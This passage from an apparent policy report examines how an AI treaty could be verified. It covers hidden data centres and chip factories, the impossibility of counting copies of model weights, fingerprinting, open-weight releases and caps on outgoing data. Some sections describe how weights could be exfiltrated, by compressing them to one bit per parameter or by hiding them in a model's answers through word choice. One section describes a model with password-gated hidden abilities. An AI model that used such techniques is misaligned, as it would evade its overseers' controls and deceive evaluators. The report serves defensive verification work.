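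An owner could hide a data centre in similar ways, by putting it inside a factory that already has cooling towers and a large power supply, or by building it underground. Teague and colleagues also examined seabed sites and judged them less likely than either of these, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand.

Other technical methods help only a little. Monitoring network traffic can miss a training run because the heavy traffic stays inside the cluster, and an owner can cut the remaining connections to the outside. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could reveal an underground site, but they have to be close to it, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion. An owner could also defeat the sensors by damping the vibrations.

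### Paper trails and people

As sites get smaller and harder to see, inspectors would have to rely more on documents and witnesses. A government has strong powers to search its own territory. *Article V Chip Consolidation* suggests that a government could require reports from the owners of every cluster above the limit, go through distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send the police if it suspected smuggling. International inspectors would watch this search.

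Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could also reveal hidden sites. If a company with no known data centre ordered large chillers and transformers, inspectors would have reason to visit. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post named after anti-money-laundering checks, proposes pooling procurement data and similar records, and mentions a tool for searching Ukrainian government purchases to estimate the country's computing capacity.

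These methods seem well suited to finding chips that private owners forgot or tried to keep. They work much less well if the government running the search is also hiding the chips, since it controls the police, the utilities and many of the records. Foreign suppliers' records are then the most useful documents because the government can't alter them, but they identify only the first buyer.

Whistleblowers are more useful against a dishonest government, and the more people know about a secret site, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is 95 per cent. With 20 people, which might be all that a cluster of 1,000 chips needs, it is 18 per cent.

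Iraq's secret nuclear programme is a reason to distrust this arithmetic. Thousands of people worked on it for years, and inspectors heard nothing from them until the country had lost a war. People who fear the same secret police do not decide independently whether to stay silent. An agreement could make witnesses more likely to come forward by offering them and their families asylum and money, but it would be hard to know how much more likely.

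Intelligence agencies can combine all these sources with intercepted messages and informants, and *Article V Chip Consolidation* assumes that they already know where the large data centres are. An international inspectorate could not rely on their claims alone, because governments may hide how they learned something and rivals may suspect them of making it up. The inspectorate would need the right to visit a suspected site at short notice, which Scher and colleagues include in their treaty as challenge inspections.

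The order of the search also matters. *Article V Chip Consolidation* considers giving owners of more than 100,000 chips ten days to declare them and owners of more than 10,000 another 30 days, so that inspectors could start with the clusters they can find. But owners of smaller clusters would have over a month to hide them.

### Hidden chip factories

A state could also try to make chips that never appear in any sales record. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a lesser problem for now, because factories for frontier AI chips are so large and complex.

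As the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, older and simpler chips could become good enough, which would make a secret chip factory more realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect such a factory to be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. A hundred chips fit in a container, while even an outdated production line needs a clean room, a great deal of pure water and hundreds of processing steps. Inspectors would therefore lose the ability to find hidden data centres before they lost the ability to find hidden factories.

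This argument is more convincing for a factory built from nothing than for one in plain sight. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei was building chip factories under other companies' names, and a plant that openly makes chips for cars could print AI chips on some of its wafers. Satellite images would not reveal the real owner or the AI chips. Inspectors would do better to start from the register of lithography machines, because any factory with an immersion machine could make AI chips, whatever its owner says it makes.

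## Can model weights be counted at all?

Model weights are a file that anyone with access can copy in minutes, so neither item accountancy nor a material balance can show how many copies exist. A hidden data centre, by contrast, takes up space, uses power and needs chips from a factory. Inspectors can still check some narrower claims about a weights file, such as where it came from and which chips are running it.

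### Why copying leaves no gap in the books

A material balance relies on conservation, since a store that loses plutonium has less of it afterwards. Suppose a company declares one copy of a model at the start of the month, reports no transfers, and shows inspectors one copy at the end. The material unaccounted for is

MUF = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

The result would be the same if an employee had made a hundred copies and taken them home. Better instruments would not help, because the count of declared copies is already exact.

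Destruction is just as hard to confirm. Inspectors can watch an owner wipe a drive, but they cannot tell whether it held the last copy. When South Africa gave up its bombs, the IAEA could at least work out how much enriched uranium its enrichment plant could have made, but there is no such limit on the number of copies of a file.

Even the number of legitimate copies keeps changing. A company that offers a model to the public loads it onto many servers at once, keeps backups, and saves intermediate versions during training.

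### Looking for one copy among a billion drives

A trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) at one byte each fill one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary drive, and some memory cards the size of a fingernail hold as much. If a model is dangerous, a single copy is already a significant quantity (SQ), because whoever has it can make more. D is therefore 1, and the sampling formula becomes

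n = N(1 − b)

To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single copy of a model's weights, inspectors would have to check 90 per cent of the places where the file could be. In a secure building with 1,000 drives, that means checking 900. In a whole country, the file could be on any server, laptop or memory card, and the owner could also rent storage abroad, so nobody can list all the places to check. If the world had a billion suitable drives, the 580,000 checks a year estimated for a chip inspectorate would have a 0.06 per cent chance of finding the copy.

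Inspectors would be more likely to find a copy if there were more of them. With 1,000 copies among the billion drives, 2.3 million checks would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. But seizing one copy would only prove that somebody had copied the model, and the other copies would still work. Recovering a stolen fuel assembly, by contrast, returns the material to the store.

An owner could also move the file during the inspection, since a fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Or the owner could encrypt the file so that it looks like random data to anyone without the key, and inspectors could miss it even if they examined every drive in the country.

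### When a file no longer matches its fingerprint

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a registry with an entry for each model. Each entry would include a fingerprint of the weights, the developer's name, test results, and the total computation used, including the computation behind any earlier models the model was built on.

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of the whole file. If a file's hash matches one in the registry, inspectors can be practically certain that they have the registered model. A mismatch is much less informative, because changing one parameter in a trillion produces a completely different hash even though the model behaves as before.

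Developers routinely change far more than that. They fine-tune models with further training, merge several models into one, and shrink files through quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Kimi. A registry that held only K3's hash would have no match for it.

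#### Tracing derived models

Some fingerprints survive such changes because they capture how a model behaves. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model by internal patterns linked to its refusal of harmful requests. In a test, the method traced all 76 modified models, including quantized and merged ones, to the correct one of six original families. The fingerprints of eight independently trained models showed almost no similarity to one another, so false matches look unlikely.

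This is good evidence that inspectors could trace a model after common modifications, the only kind tested. But the test started from six known model families, and a government hiding a stolen model could train it specifically to defeat the fingerprint. Inspectors would also need access to the suspect file.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, looked for fingerprints in the text a model writes, so an inspector would only need to ask it questions. They could still detect differences between versions of the same model with small add-ons. They also found traces in distilled models, which learn from another model's answers.

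Distillation is a particular problem for a registry because the new model has its own weights and may share none of the original's. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes detecting it by marking the original model's answers, making certain words slightly more likely to appear. A model trained on those answers also becomes more likely to use those words, and the owner can test for this. The method works only if the owner marked the answers before anyone collected them.

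Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors could test directly for distillation, since it can use standard methods and an ordinary amount of computation. Tracking all the output of large models to see whether it ends up in training data would probably be infeasible. They suggest assuming that developers will use distillation and setting the rules accordingly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is slightly more hopeful, noting that a model's refusals might keep dangerous capabilities out of the answers a copier collects.

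These methods help only once inspectors have found a suspicious model. If a government runs a copy in secret and nobody outside can query it, inspectors have no text to test.

### Weights that anyone can download

Many developers give their weights away. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights released for anyone to download and run. Lambert's timeline of important releases starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Meta meant to share LLaMA only with approved researchers, but somebody put it on a file-sharing network about a week later, and takedown requests failed to remove it. Lambert's October 2026 lecture still links to a copy from an account other than Meta's.

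Recent releases are much larger. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in early November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Huawei has announced support for running it on its own AI systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Withholding Nvidia chips would therefore not be enough to stop people from using it.

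If Moonshot deleted the file, everyone who had downloaded it could still run it and pass it on. Suppose 1,000 people had copies and each was 99.9 per cent likely to delete them on request, which is presumably more likely than in reality. The chance that every copy disappeared would be 37 per cent. With 10,000 people, it would be about 0.005 per cent.

Open models are also close behind the best closed ones, whose weights stay with their developers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap in cyberattack and defence skills at six to seven months. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a new capability usually becomes downloadable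 within three to seven months.

Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban could still prevent future releases by companies that obeyed it, but it would not affect the files already on people's drives. A treaty would therefore have to assume that any state or group with enough hardware can run every open-weight model released so far.

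### What inspectors can still verify

For models that remain closed, inspectors can check a declared file, its origin, the chips it runs on and the data leaving the building, but none of these checks rules out a hidden copy made earlier.

#### The file and its origin

Inspectors could hash a declared file inside a trusted cluster, without seeing the weights, and compare the result with the registry. A match would show that the file is the model the owner registered and testers examined. But the owner might show inspectors one file and use another, so inspectors would also have to check what the chips are running.

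Baker and colleagues would check where the file came from by re-running parts of its training. This would show which data and how much computation went into the file, provided inspectors could recognise a forged training record.

Even a genuine training record might not reveal what the model can do. Harack and colleagues describe a model trained to hide its dangerous abilities unless the user enters a password. The hash would match, the training record would be real, and the model would look harmless in tests. Inspectors might find the hidden behavior by examining the code or the training data, but developers consider their code one of their most sensitive secrets.

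#### The chips running the model

Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to check that a chip has a particular model in its memory. Inspectors would send the chip a random problem that it could solve only by using that model's weights, with a deadline of about 50 milliseconds. Loading a different model takes seconds or longer, so a chip running something else could not switch in time. Inspectors would challenge all the declared chips at once so that one chip could not answer for another.

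Nobody has designed a suitable problem yet. It would have to be hard to shortcut and quick enough not to disrupt the chip's normal work. Another option is for each chip to keep a signed log of every model it loads. The log would cover the time between challenges, but it could only be trusted if the owner couldn't extract the chip's secret key.

Inspectors could use either method to learn what declared chips were running, but they would not send challenges to undeclared chips or receive logs from them. As with Shavit's firmware, an owner with physical access to the chips might be able to defeat these checks, so they would work best in buildings where inspectors can watch the hardware.

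#### The data leaving the building

A limit on outgoing data can slow theft even if nobody notices the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that through its connections.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft security standard for AI companies. It aims to protect weights against the most capable states, in operations with budgets of up to a billion dollars and the equivalent of 1,000 experts. The weights would stay in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated group of machines in one building. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, and larger transfers would have to go out on encrypted drives.

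The time needed to steal a model is its file size divided by the daily limit on outgoing data. A thief can shorten this time by compressing the weights. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that compression to one bit per parameter is probably feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards.

| What leaks out | Size | At 10 GB a day | At 1 GB a day | At 0.1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
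| 1 trillion parameters at one byte each | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| 1 trillion parameters at one bit each | 125 GB | 13 days | 125 days | 3.4 years |
| 100 billion parameters at one bit each | 12.5 GB | 30 hours | 13 days | 125 days |

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. As better methods make smaller models more capable, the cap would have to get tighter.

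A tight cap on outgoing data suits a laboratory that uses a model for its own research, but a public service may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled one of its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by choosing particular words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate, trusted server recompute the answers from the same random starting point. The two servers should produce almost exactly the same words, so a thief could hide little data in the answers without being detected.

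In a test of the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information could still carry stolen data. At 1,000 GB of outgoing traffic a day, that limit would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Compressing the weights from one byte to one bit per parameter would cut the time to about 25 days. The method does not cover a model that is meant to reveal its own weights.

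*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text, which would allow a lower cap because text shrinks much more than weights do. The most capable model could also send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text.

These defences protect an owner who wants to keep the weights inside, but under a treaty the owner could be the one taking them out. A government that runs the building could bypass the cap or carry out a memory card the size of a fingernail, so inspectors would have to check every encrypted drive that left and search people at the exits.

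Containment would also have to start before training and never lapse. Inspectors can measure plutonium again after a camera fails at a store, but if the data cap fails even briefly, no later measurement can show whether a copy of the weights left. Harack and colleagues identify a similar problem when one state shares AI knowledge with another, because the recipient can hardly prove that it will not copy or sell what it received.

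### Are weights like bomb designs?

Weights are more like a nuclear weapon design than like plutonium. Material accountancy does not cover designs, and they have spread. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without secret information, and they succeeded. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan later supplied a design to Libya and kept others as computer files. Switzerland seized some of these files and ordered their destruction in 2007, but in 2009 the government said it had found copies in the federal prosecutor's archives.

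Governments can tolerate this because a design is harmless without uranium or plutonium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes a similar case for controlling computing power, because hardware is physical and states can deny access to it, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. If weights are useless without chips, perhaps inspectors can count the chips instead.

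Whether that works depends on how many chips a model needs. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so dividing the size of the weights by 80 GB gives the minimum number. The table compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with two older open models, at two bytes per parameter and after quantization to four bits per parameter. Quantizing to four bits usually makes a model only slightly worse.

| Model | Parameters | H100s at two bytes each | H100s at four bits each |
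|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 70 | 18 |

A real system needs some extra memory for the text it is working on, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still needs about a fiftieth of the 960 H100s that made up one SQ for training. Eighteen H100s is just above the strictest proposed limit of 16 for an unmonitored group, but a group of chips with more memory could stay below it. Ten of Nvidia's H200s could hold the compressed weights, and they compute no faster than ten H100s.

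Someone who can accept slow output may not need AI chips to run a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or piece of a word, and these take up 52 GB at four bits each. An ordinary server that can hold the whole model in memory and read 500 GB a second could produce up to about ten tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person asking for help.

A bomb design also leaves the builder with years of work. Weights are a finished product that needs only standard software.

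The comparison therefore works only for some dangers. If a model is dangerous only when thousands of copies work together, for example to speed up AI research, inspectors can look for the large cluster needed to run them. If one copy could help one person make a biological weapon, the hardware needed to run it is too common to count. The best chance to stop such a model is before training finishes, while the developer still needs hundreds or thousands of chips.
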